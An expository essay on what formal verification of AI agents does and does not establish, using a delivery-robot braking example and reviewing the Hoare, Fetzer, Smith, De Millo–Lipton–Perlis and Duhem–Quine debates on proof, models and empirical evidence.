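# Empirical justification of formal verification frameworks for AI agents

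## What is proved, and what is assumed, when an AI agent is verified

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers rely on it routinely, and programmers have used it on software such as device drivers. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions with some independence, such as mobile robots, uncrewed aircraft and assistants built on large language models that operate other software. The proof applies to a mathematical description of the agent. It does not show that the description matches the actual agent or that the requirement is the one people wanted, and trusting the proof also means assuming that the software that checked it works. Observation can clearly help answer some of these questions, but its role in others is doubtful, and the problem of empirically justifying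 verification frameworks is to determine which are which.

### Specification, model, proof and checker

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure as having three inputs: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E) and a property to verify (Φ). The verifier outputs yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, which is an execution of the system that violates the property. S and E together form the model, the mathematical description that the proof is about. Φ is the specification, a formal statement of what the agent must or must not do. A proof is a series of steps from the model to the specification, each allowed by a rule, and a checker is a program that checks those steps.

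The standard notation M ⊨ φ means that the model M satisfies the specification φ, that is, φ is true on every execution M allows, including those no engineer thought of. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) also gives a second form, ⊢ ψ_S ⇒ φ, where the formula ψ_S describes the system and ⊢ means that "if ψ_S, then φ" can be derived using the rules of the logic. Since being derivable is different from being true, a derivation is worth having only if the rules never lead from true statements to a false one.

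For agents built on language models, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, replace M with the agent's plan. A plan π is a finite sequence of actions, and π ⊨ φ might mean that the plan authenticates the user before it touches any data. Checking a plan is a smaller task than verifying the agent that writes it, because the result covers only that plan and each new plan needs its own check.

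A model and a specification can look alike on paper. *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports the philosopher Raymond Turner's way of telling them apart: if the system does not match the model, the engineer corrects the model, but if it does not match the specification, the engineer corrects the system.

### How the checking works

Model checking treats the agent as a set of states with permitted steps between them. The specification is a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". An algorithm searches all the model's possible executions for one that violates the formula. For example, an engineer might describe a robot approaching a wall by its distance in half-metres and its speed in a few coarse levels. The checker follows every permitted step from every starting pair of distance and speed. If it reaches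 a state where the distance is zero and the speed is above zero, it prints the sequence of steps that led there. The search needs little human guidance, but the number of states multiplies with each added variable.

Theorem proving derives the specification from axioms by rules of inference, so it can deal with infinitely many states at once. A typical proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, and a person usually has to find it. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that a wheeled robot never collides with a stationary obstacle. Their invariant was that the distance to the obstacle always exceeds the braking distance. KeYmaera carried out 85% of the steps across the paper's proofs automatically, but the researchers supplied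 the crucial invariants.

A runtime monitor is a program that checks whether stated conditions still hold while the agent operates, and it can trigger a fallback, such as an emergency stop, when they fail. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) gives engine heat and an aircraft's position within its authorised airspace as examples of what monitors check. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes controller monitors, which test whether the verified controller permits an action, from model monitors, which test whether the latest sensor readings are consistent with the model. A monitor covers only the execution in progress. Testing has a similar limit because testers can try only finitely many inputs for a finite time, so passing every test does not rule out a failure on the next run.

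### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot has two parts. A planner, a neural network trained on earlier journeys, proposes speeds. A small verified controller caps them at 2 m/s, and at zero, with the brakes on, once the sensors detect an obstacle in the path. The model used in the proof lets the planner propose any speed, so the proof does not depend on what the network has learned. Researchers have built real systems on this pattern. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) pairs an untrusted controller with a verified monitor and a braking fallback, with proofs that extend to the machine code. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) restricts a learning agent to provably safe actions in a similar way.

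The model makes three assumptions. The speed v is at most 2 m/s, the reaction delay t between detection and braking is at most 0.5 s, and the brakes slow the robot by b, which is at least 1 m/s². During the delay the robot covers at most vt. Braking from speed v to rest takes a further v²/(2b). The stopping distance is therefore

d = vt + v²/(2b).

This distance grows with v and t and shrinks as b grows, so its worst case is at the limits of the three assumptions, where it equals 2 × 0.5 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 3 m. The theorem is therefore that, in every execution the model allows, the robot stops short of any stationary obstacle it detects more than 3 m away. Mitsch and colleagues use a longer condition, v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv), because their robot may accelerate at a rate A during the delay ε. With A = 0, it reduces to the formula for the delivery robot, whose speed cap already limits what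 acceleration could add.

If someone mops the floor and b falls to 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance becomes 1 + 4 = 5 m. The robot would then hit an obstacle detected just over 3 m away at about 1.4 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it applies only if b is at least 1 m/s², and on the wet floor that condition fails. Capping the speed at 1.5 m/s would bring the stopping distance back to 3 m, but something has to detect the wet floor first. A monitor that measures deceleration only during braking gets its first reading when the robot already needs the extra 2 m.

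### The five claims

In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) explains that what a proof shows depends on which property it is about, on the model with its assumptions and simplifications, and on how well the formal description matches the system people actually use. Dykstra treats these as the conditions under which formal evidence means anything, not as weaknesses. For the theorem about the robot to hold in a real corridor, five claims must be true, and they differ in how they can be known. Knowledge is a priori when its justification does not depend on observation, as with 1 + 2 = 3, and empirical when it does, as with how much grip a floor has.

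| Claim | In the robot's case | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic claim: the formal system is consistent and its rules preserve truth | The prover's rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion | Deduction, from further assumptions (disputed) |
| Tool claim: the software and hardware that check the proof apply that system correctly | The prover, and the computer it ran on, accepted only valid steps | Observation, with some deduction (disputed) |
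| Proof claim: the model satisfies the specification | The three limits imply a stop within 3 m | Deduction |
| Model claim: the deployed agent and its environment behave as the model describes, in every respect the proof relies on | The real floor, brakes and sensors keep within the limits | Observation (its reach is disputed) |
| Intent claim: the specification expresses what the people concerned want | Operator and bystanders want a robot that avoids stationary obstacles in this sense | Human judgement (disputed) |

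The proof claim is the least troublesome. Establishing that the three limits imply 3 m doesn't require driving a robot, and no collision could refute it. The robot's proof fits in a paragraph, but real proofs can run to tens of thousands of lines, so people leave the checking to a machine.

Deduction can only partly support the logic claim. Logicians can prove a formal system consistent, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system with explicitly stated axioms and ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof has to rely on something outside the system. The theorem does not apply to the simpler arithmetic of real numbers that the robot's inequality needs, but it does apply to the much stronger systems behind general-purpose provers. Many philosophers think the remaining confidence is justified a priori, while others count a long record of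 use without contradiction as evidence.

The tool claim involves the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a verification result to hold but that the proof itself does not check. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) argues that proofs about real-world artefacts always depend on such a base. Its own includes the soundness of the prover HOL4, a processor that conforms to its official specification, an unverified linker (the program that joins compiled pieces of code) and an operating system that does not crash. Only HOL4 belongs to the tool claim. The processor and the operating system run the finished driver, so trust in them falls under the model claim. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) adds a different kind of assumption, that its formal specification faithfully captures the published standard, and leaves this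 to human review and testing.

Engineers can shrink the trusted base. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) relies only on the kernel of the proof assistant Lean, a compact program that re-checks every step, to verify mathematical claims. No human reads the proofs, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Reviewers confirm only that the proof passed the check and that it proves the intended statement. The same project needed three different checkers to connect its specification to hardware, and their results conflicted twice before the team reconciled them, which is an empirical finding about the tools. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports a second, independent certification for 95.9% of the proof obligations in one software library. The remaining 87 obligations still relied on a single solver, and every certificate depended on a trusted parser to read the input as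 its author meant it. It is disputed whether proving a checker correct makes its reliability a mathematical claim or only moves the empirical assumption to the chip.

Verification researchers are unusually blunt about the model claim. Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification can show the absence of bugs in the model but cannot show whether the model is realistic. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) likewise states that a safety proof holds only to the extent that the model is adequate, and according to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), only measurements can show whether the model represents controls and environment faithfully. Validation means checking by observation that a model represents its target well enough for its purpose. In *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical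 Systems* (2026), validation checks whether the conditions under which the proof was made still hold in the experiment, so it need not recheck what was proved. For the robot, this means measuring speed, delay and braking. Counting journeys without a collision is a poor substitute, because a robot with almost any brakes would avoid a collision if nothing stood in its way.

It is less clear how much such measurements can cover. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even list the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. The robot's model has no variable for water, which matters only because it changes b. An engineer who had never thought of mops would have had no reason to measure b on a wet floor.

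The intent claim can fail even when the specification is simple and written by experts. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that they and their colleagues programmed with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. When fire broke out in the dark, the house was meant to switch on the lights and evacuate people. But people needed light to leave, so switching on the lights was a means to the evacuation. Because the lights had a negative value, the principle forbade the plan. The reasoner applied its rules correctly, but its developers had not foreseen the result, and those who first built the system could not agree on how to fix it.

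The delivery robot's specification has the same kind of gaps. It permits the robot to stop in front of a fire door, and a robot that never leaves the depot satisfies it. When a machine writes the formula, it may also mistranslate the description. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, language models produced semantically correct versions of natural-language descriptions in a formal planning language only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time, although they give seven of their nine principal findings the lowest grade of certainty. Running scenarios and asking people whether they like the outcome can help, but this still depends on human judgment. It is also disputable whether people always have a settled intention for the specification to match.

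### What it takes for evidence to support a claim

Confirmation is the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis. In the Bayesian account, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H when it raises the probability of H (P(H | E) > P(H)). If H is not already certain or impossible, this happens exactly when E is more likely if H is true than if H is false.

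Suppose an engineer gives a probability of 0.60 to the hypothesis H that the robot's brakes reach 1 m/s² on every floor it will meet. The brakes then reach that figure in all fifty trials. If H is true, the probability of this result is, say, 0.95, since gauges sometimes misread. If all the trials took place on dry floors, a robot that fails only on wet floors would pass them all with a probability of, say, 0.90, and Bayes' theorem raises the engineer's probability for H from 0.60 to only 0.61. If half the trials took place on wet floors, the same robot would pass them all with a probability of perhaps 0.10, and the engineer's probability rises to 0.93. These numbers are invented, but in general fifty successes can be almost no evidence for a hypothesis if they would have been about as likely had it been false.

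To predict a gauge reading from H, the engineer must also assume that the gauge is accurate and that the test robot's brakes resemble those of the fleet. These are called auxiliary assumptions. If the reading is 0.7, the fault may lie with the brakes or with the gauge. Confirmation holism builds on this point and is the view that evidence supports or counts against sets of statements, not single statements.

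### Frameworks in use, and the views about them

Evidence might or might not support the choice of formal language itself. For robots, the most common pairing is a state-transition model with a specification in temporal logic. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) counted 90 uses of temporal logic for stating properties and 21 of its probabilistic variant, and 58 of the 65 papers with that pairing used model checking. Logics of belief and goals add operators such as "the agent believes that", and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes how the model checker AJPF verifies agent programs against formulas of this kind. Markov decision processes assign a probability to each outcome of an action. Seshia and colleagues recommend a version that also represents uncertainty about those probabilities when they come from data.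 Users of general-purpose proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and HOL4 can state any of the other frameworks inside them.

People who accept everything in the robot example can still disagree about what the collision on the wet floor is evidence against. Some hold that the verified statement belongs to mathematics, so the collision does not count against it. Critics reply that anyone who calls a running robot "verified" has made a prediction about a physical thing. Confirmation holists think the collision counts against the whole body of assumptions, including, in principle, logic. Their opponents answer that a decelerometer and a dry stretch of corridor are enough to trace the collision to b. More ambitious empiricists hold that successful use supports logic and mathematics themselves, while more modest ones hold that success gives engineers a reason to choose a framework but no reason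 to think it true.

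## Is a claim about a running program mathematical or empirical?

A few lines of code in the delivery robot's controller cap its speed. The sentence "this program never sets a speed above 2 m/s" could be about that code as a mathematical object, or about the circuit board running it in one particular robot. Computer scientists and philosophers argued over this difference from the late 1960s to the early 1990s. They were discussing ordinary software, but their arguments also apply to the verified part of an agent, which is usually ordinary software.

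### The case that correctness is a theorem

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, called programming an exact science, because in principle one can deduce from a program's text everything it will do in a given environment. He supplied axioms and rules of inference for the purpose. In the logic that grew out of them, {P} S {Q} means that if condition P holds before program S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards. The axiom for assignments, the instructions that give a variable a value, is

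{Q[e/x]} x := e {Q}

where Q[e/x] is the condition Q with the expression e written in place of x. To make sure that Q will be true of x once x has the value e, it is enough to check that Q is already true of e.

Suppose the robot's planner proposes a speed p, and the controller sets v := 2 if p > 2 and v := p otherwise. The goal is to prove that v ≤ 2 afterwards. For the first branch, the axiom requires 2 ≤ 2, which is true. For the second, it requires p ≤ 2, which holds because the program takes that branch only when p > 2 is false. So v ≤ 2 whatever speed the planner proposes. The proof covers infinitely many proposals and doesn't require running the robot.

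Edsger Dijkstra, the other main defender of this view, held that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. Even a program that takes only two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

Besides this practical argument for proof, there is a separate argument that observation is irrelevant to the theorem, based on how people explain failures. If the controller outputs 3 when the planner has proposed 5, a defender of Hoare's view concludes that the machine did not run the program. Similarly, if a pocket calculator displays 13 for 7 + 5, people blame the calculator rather than arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a version of this idea from the philosopher William Duncan, who regards a program as a specification that the machine has to meet, so that any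 mismatch is a malfunction of the machine. If every apparent counterexample counts as a hardware fault, no observation can be evidence for or against the theorem, including any number of faultless runs.

Hahnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, compares the electrons in a memory cell with the ink in "f(x) = x²". Both are physical representations of something mathematical, and smudging the ink doesn't change the function. He adds that an automatic chain of tools leads from a program's text to its execution, whereas nothing comparable connects a mathematical model of a physical object with that object. This is an advantage because an engineer can load the program into the robot, but an astronomer can't make a planet follow the equations.

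The view needs one qualification, which Hoare included by referring to a given environment. The statement p + 1 > p is a theorem about the integers, but it is false in the 32-bit arithmetic of many processors, where adding 1 to the largest number gives the smallest. Both arithmetics are mathematically valid, and somebody has to find out which one the robot's processor uses. Hoare also wrote in the same paper that once people had proved the program, its compiler and the hardware correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit their confidence. Forty years later, in *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled that he had wanted axioms like those Euclid used to formalise the measurement of land. The comparison also supports his opponents, because a surveyor has to check whether a field is flat before applying Euclid's theorems about triangles to it, even though the theorems are true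 either way.

### Smith and the moonrise

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had detected the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argued that a proof that the warning system's program was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

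Smith's argument starts from how people build such systems. The designers first model the situation, deciding what kinds of things it contains and which of their features matter. They then write a specification and a program in terms of that model. A proof of correctness shows that anything that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. Logicians have a well-developed theory, confusingly called model theory, of how descriptions and programs relate to models. Smith argues that nobody has a theory of how models relate to the world, and that a correctness proof does not address that relation. He therefore wanted computer scientists to stop using the word "correctness" and call what they prove "relative consistency".

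Suppose a much simplified warning system models only two sources of radar echoes, missiles and background noise, and assumes that noise always stays below a certain strength. A programmer could then prove that the alarm sounds exactly when missiles are coming. The proof would be valid and would pass a proof checker. But the moon would still set off the alarm, because it returns a strong echo and is not in the model. In the terms of the robot example, the proof claim is true and the model claim is false. According to Smith, simulating the system beforehand would not have helped either, because programmers build simulations from the same sort of model.

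Smith gives another example that involves no physical objects. A programmer wants to split a number C into two factors and specifies that A × B = C. She proves that her program meets this specification, gives it 14, and gets back 1 and 14. She adds the condition that neither factor may be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 still meets the specification. This failure belongs to the intent claim. Smith still considers proofs useful, because constructing one forces people to make their model explicit and exposes many bugs.

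Smith's strongest conclusion, which goes further than these examples, is that reasoning based on models can never be guaranteed correct, because every model leaves things out. But an omission does no harm in itself. The robot's model has no variable for the colour of the walls, and this does not weaken the 3 m theorem. Smith partly concedes this when he says that all models fail to match the world in indefinitely many ways and that the warning system's model failed in a way that mattered. He needs the narrower claim that nobody can prove that the omissions are harmless. That claim seems right, because such a proof would have to be about some richer model, and the same doubt would arise about that one. It leaves open whether people can have good evidence, short of proof, that a model is adequate.

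### Fetzer's charge of equivocation

The philosopher James Fetzer turned the contrast between proof and machine into an argument that program verification, understood as a guarantee of performance, is impossible even in theory. His article, Fetzer (1988), *Program Verification*, and his later replies to critics support this reconstruction:

1. The proponents of program verification want a mathematical method that guarantees how a program will perform.
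2. Deductive proof gives conclusive results about abstract things, whose properties follow from axioms and definitions.
3. An algorithm is abstract. It is a logical structure that no machine can execute as such, so a proof can settle whether it is correct.
4. A program that a machine can execute is a causal model of such a structure. Once loaded, it makes the machine do things.
5. People can know what a causal system will do only with the uncertainty that goes with all empirical knowledge.
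6. A proof therefore cannot guarantee a program's performance. For physical systems, the most anyone can have is a verification that is relative to assumptions and inconclusive.
7. The phrase "program verification" hides this, because "program" means the abstract structure when someone gives the proof and the thing in the machine when someone relies on it.

Fetzer also warned that people have little to gain and much to lose by pursuing guarantees that nobody can give. His article appeared in the computing profession's main journal when verification was attracting millions of dollars a year, and it drew angry letters. Some of the letter writers accused him of knowing nothing about the field, but that accusation did not address any of the seven steps in his argument.

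*Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a message to a system safety mailing list, refutes the claim that nothing can be proved about a physical program. Every program, including one running on real hardware, satisfies a specification that is logically equivalent to TRUE, such as "the robot stops or it does not stop", and the proof takes a single inference. But such a specification rules out no behaviour, so a robot that drives into a wall also satisfies it. Step 5 still applies to any specification that the robot could violate.

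Three verification researchers, Bevier, Young and a different Smith, described software and hardware in finer and finer detail, down to the logic gates, until the only gap left was between a physical AND gate and the mathematical function it stands for. They argued that this gap is too small to matter, and that anyone who objects to it would have to reject all of physical science. They regarded verification as a physical science that aims at highly accurate predictions about programs on computers. The mathematician and logician Jon Barwise thought this conceded too much, because it abandoned Hoare's claim that verification is mathematics.

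Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, proposed that verification is applied mathematics, in which one proves theorems about a mathematical model and has separate reasons, usually empirical, for thinking that the model fits. He called confusing a model with the thing it models the Fallacy of Identification, and found it on both sides of the debate. Against step 4, he distinguished between the program as an abstract type and its instances in particular machines, which have causal effects. A proof is about the type, and how much it shows about an instance depends on how well the model fits. Barwise was fairly optimistic about that fit, because people design computers and understand them better than most things they model. He agreed with Fetzer that proof cannot give certainty about a machine, but replied that the same is true of every other use of mathematics.

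Barwise was much less hopeful about proofs about whole systems in their surroundings. A program may correctly compute an algorithm that is wrong for its setting. A proof that covered this would need a model of the environment and of the users, including what they believe and want, and Barwise thought modelling the solar system was easy by comparison. An agent that moves among people or acts on their instructions is a system of this kind. For the delivery robot, the gap between the code and the processor is probably the smallest of the gaps that matter.

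Barwise had quoted Hoare's sentence about an exact science without the words "in any given environment", and Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to complain. Barwise replied that the missing words are ambiguous. They may refer to the actual surroundings in which a computer runs, in which case Fetzer's argument applies, or to a mathematical description of those surroundings, in which case proof is possible but only as useful as the description is accurate. Dudley had also found that critics left out the continuation of Hoare's best-known statement of his view, from 1986. After declaring that computers are mathematical machines and programs are mathematical expressions, Hoare added that these were philosophical and moral principles and that all the actual evidence was against them. It is hard to find anyone who held that a theorem alone establishes what a physical computer will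 do.

In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary. He points out that physicists have proved theorems about models of the world since Newton, and that E = mc² is a theorem with dramatic physical effects. The example does not quite support his point, because although deriving the equation from the postulates of relativity is mathematics, physicists believe that it holds of actual matter because of measurements, as step 5 would lead one to expect. Paulson in effect accepts Fetzer's premises but denies that they should trouble anyone.

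His account of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers have verified all its functions, gives an example. The developers still test timing, code whose behaviour the proof assumes, and configurations of the kernel that the proof leaves out. They also test verified code to confirm that the interface is the one they intended. The interface test checks the intent claim, and most of the other tests check the model claim. Paulson doubts that testing alone would be enough, because a program's behaviour in some conditions is a poor guide to its behaviour in others. An experienced driver can judge from a half-hour drive how a car would manage on a steep hill, but a program can run well in testing and still fail under one exact condition that seems irrelevant.

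New information can undermine a conclusion about a running program, whether the conclusion rests on proof or on testing. Suppose an engineer concludes, from either one, that the robot's controller will keep to 2 m/s. If she then learns that the memory chip is faulty, she has to withdraw the conclusion, although the proof and the test log are unchanged. Philosophers call reasoning defeasible when new information can undermine it without showing any mistake in it. The deduction inside the proof is not defeasible, but the step from the theorem to the controller is, and no further proof would change that.

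### Proofs that nobody reads

An older objection would apply even if programs were purely mathematical. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that a proof does not by itself make mathematicians believe a theorem. They come to believe it after colleagues have listened to the proof, retold it in their own terms, generalised the result and used it elsewhere without running into contradictions. This process exposes mistakes, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

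Proofs about programs never go through anything like this. De Millo and colleagues imagine a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification, and they are sure that nobody will read it, let alone sketch it for a friend. They object that such proofs are long, shallow and dull, and that a proof of one program is of no use to someone working on another. Since nobody will read the verification, they conclude, nobody has a reason to believe it. Some philosophers would go further and deny that it is a proof at all, because they hold that a person must be able to survey a proof, an idea that goes back to Wittgenstein.

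Fetzer disagreed. He held that only formal proofs are genuine proofs, and that what mathematicians publish are sketches of them. Barwise thought this was the Fallacy of Identification again. Mathematicians had been proving things for two thousand years before logicians invented formal proofs, which are a mathematical model of proving and leave some of it out. For example, a mathematician may prove one case and say that the others follow by symmetry, but Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule that allows this.

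The obvious answer to De Millo and colleagues is to have a machine read the proof, and seL4 shows that this can work for a real program. They had anticipated this answer and thought it hopeless, predicting that an automatic verifier would always print "NOT VERIFIED" for any real program. They were wrong partly because they were thinking of a machine that would find the proof unaided, and checking a proof that people have helped to construct is far easier.

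Their other reply was that trust in such a machine would be blind faith. This objection is more serious, but they underrated what people can know about a proof checker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Arkoudas and Bringsjord that a checker's small size usually makes it easier to verify. Many people can read a small checker, and many projects can use the same one. If it survives this scrutiny and use, people can come to believe in it much as De Millo and colleagues describe for theorems, except that the social process applies to the checker instead of to each separate proof.

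Human reading doesn't set a very high standard either. Suppose a careful reader has a lapse of attention on one line in 10,000. The chance that she gets through 20,000 lines without a lapse is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. This lapse rate is invented, but any realistic rate makes unaided reading of very long proofs look unreliable. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who had proved contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find the error in each other's work. Opinion shifted toward the American result only when a third group obtained it by another route. If both groups had written their proofs formally, a checker would have rejected at least one, unless the formal versions of the results did not contradict each other or the axioms were inconsistent.

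Their objection still applies to the specification, because a person still has to read it. People's requirements are informal and the specification is formal, so no formal proof can show that one captures the other. This hardly matters for the 3 m theorem, because anyone can read it. But computing the payroll of the French national railway took more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specification of an operating system could fill volumes. Everything De Millo and colleagues say about unreadable proofs also applies to a specification that nobody reads with understanding, and a proof checker does not help, because it takes the specification as given. They also warn that when engineers keep adjusting the program and the specification until the two agree, they are no longer comparing independent things.

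They also feared the effect of the word "verified" on engineers. People tend to remove safety margins from a structure they think is provably right, so when it fails, it fails badly. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because verified programs should not have any. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be to leave off the bumper switch that cuts the motor on contact because the controller is verified, even though the switch would be useful on a wet floor.

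*I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021), a post on a computational complexity blog, describes an online event at which De Millo and Lipton still defended their article more than forty years on. The moderator agreed with them, so the blogger did not think it was much of a debate. Ladkin, in another message under the same title, grants that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable but sees little in this to worry about. He is right if the reason for believing a theorem is that a reliable process has checked every step. But if believing it properly requires seeing why it is true, a proof that only a machine has read will never be enough. Reliable checking seems to be the relevant reason for deciding whether to let a robot into a corridor.

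### What someone learns from the word "verified"

Defenders of Hoare and defenders of Fetzer can agree that if the machine behaves as the model M describes, in every respect the proof relies on, and M ⊨ φ, then the machine satisfies φ. Hoare's side wanted to protect the point that no experiment on the machine bears on whether M ⊨ φ, while Smith and Fetzer wanted to establish that nobody can know without observation that the machine behaves as M describes. Both points hold, and much of the quarrel is about which of two things should be called the "program".

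One disagreement remains about the half of the conditional that was supposed to be safe from empirical doubt. An engineer who has followed the short proof about the speed cap knows a priori that v ≤ 2, but one who has only seen a proof assistant accept 20,000 lines has not followed the proof herself. She seems to reason that the checker accepted the proof, that it accepts only valid proofs, and that the theorem is therefore true. She knows the first premise by looking at a screen, and the second is about a physical machine, which can malfunction. On this account, her knowledge of a mathematical truth is empirical, and Fetzer's step 5 applies to the proof claim as well as to the robot.

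The philosopher Tyler Burge denies this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a person may need her senses to acquire knowledge that they play no part in justifying. She must have seen red to think that red is a colour, but nothing she has seen justifies the belief. Likewise, looking at the screen would give the engineer access to the result but would not be her evidence for it.

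The comparison with red is imperfect. Someone who has the concept of red can tell just by thinking that red is a colour, but the engineer cannot reach the theorem just by thinking about the message on the screen. A long calculation on paper suits Burge's purpose better. A person who adds a column of two hundred figures relies on her eyesight, the ink and her memory of what she carried. If she learned that someone had drugged her coffee, she would withdraw the answer. Yet most people would hesitate to call the sum an empirical discovery about her brain.

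Everyone agrees that news of a hardware fault would destroy the engineer's justification. Some infer that her justification therefore rested on evidence that the hardware was sound. Burge's defenders can answer that observation can defeat a justification that doesn't rest on observation. The checker has to be reliable, on their view, but she doesn't need evidence of its reliability as a premise. Their opponents can accept the parallel with the long sum and draw the opposite conclusion. De Millo and colleagues describe mathematicians who already held that a very long proof can at best be probably correct, whoever or whatever has checked it, and for them adding two hundred figures is a milder case of the same thing.

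## The holist view that evidence bears only on the whole

Confirmation holists think that logic alone never identifies which assumption deserves the credit or the blame for a test result. In their view, everyone who tests a theory is like an engineer who learns only that a robot has hit a cupboard. Weak brakes, a dirty sensor, a bug in the proof checker or a careless specification could each explain the collision, so the engineer knows much less about what to fix than one who learns that the robot's memory chip is faulty.

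### Duhem and the speed of light in water

The physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, which dates from 1904–5, started from the fact that physicists cannot leave theory outside the laboratory. A physiologist can cut a nerve root and watch which part of the body stops moving. A physicist looking at the needle of a galvanometer has to accept a theory of electric currents before its position means anything. So anyone who tests a hypothesis H also relies on auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, some for deriving a prediction O and others for finding out whether O came true. When the prediction fails, the reasoning is:

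1. If H, A₁, …, Aₙ are all true, then O is true.
2. O is false.
3. Therefore H, A₁, …, Aₙ are not all true.

The inference is valid, but it shows only that the list contains at least one false statement.

Duhem's best-known example is an experiment that some physicists regarded as decisive. Newton had supposed that light consists of tiny projectiles, which transparent bodies attract or repel at very short distances. This and several further assumptions imply that the refractive index of water relative to air equals the speed of light in water divided by its speed in air. The index is about 1.33, so light should travel about a third faster in water. François Arago proposed comparing the two speeds, and Léon Foucault later did so and found that light travels more slowly in water. Arago concluded that light does not consist of projectiles. Duhem objected that the result refuted only Newton's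 system as a whole, and that physicists could have kept the projectiles and changed the assumptions about how water acts on them, if enough of them had wanted to. The experiment also did not prove the rival theory that light is a wave in a mechanical medium. Maxwell later described light as an electrical disturbance, a possibility Arago had not considered.

Two failed predictions can look alike but require different repairs. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, gives the example of Uranus, which did not follow the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws and auxiliary assumptions, including one about the number of planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier dropped that assumption, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from its predicted position. When Mercury's orbit shifted about 41 seconds of arc per century faster than calculated,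 Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody could find it. Astronomers could explain the discrepancy only after Einstein had replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

Duhem held that physicists eventually settle such cases by "good sense", a kind of judgment that logic does not dictate. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory that light consists of projectiles with one correction after another, and gave it up after Foucault's result. Logic did not require him to, but Duhem thought that holding out any longer would have been unreasonable. Gillies agrees, but thinks that someone still has to explain what good sense consists of. He adds that Duhem himself seems to have had little of it, since he rejected atoms, Maxwell's electrodynamics and relativity.

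Duhem also discussed an argument much like that of Hoare's defenders, who blame every wrong output on the hardware. The philosopher Édouard Le Roy held that no experiment could refute the law that freely falling bodies accelerate uniformly, because the law defines what "falling freely" means. If a body accelerates unevenly, something must be obstructing it. Duhem agreed that physicists usually reason this way and are usually right to, since otherwise they would have to rebuild mechanics. But he insisted that this is a choice, and that they may one day choose differently. For thousands of years people treated it as certain that light travels in straight lines, and even used light to decide what counts as straight, but physicists eventually gave up the law instead of continuing to explain away the bending of light round edges. Duhem contrasted all such laws with true mathematical definitions,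 such as the definition of a circle as having all its points equally far from its centre, which it would be foolish to doubt. A follower of Duhem can therefore accept that no experiment bears on the theorem v ≤ 2, and still object to an engineer who keeps blaming the hardware.

### Quine's extension to logic and mathematics

*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) removed the exemption for mathematics. The first dogma it rejects is that some statements are analytic, meaning true because of what their words mean, like "all bachelors are unmarried", while the rest depend on facts. The second is that each statement has its own range of experiences that would support it and others that would count against it. Quine thought the second dogma supports the first, because if every statement has its own evidence, an analytic statement would be the extreme case that any experience would support. But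 he held that statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body", and that this body is the whole of science.

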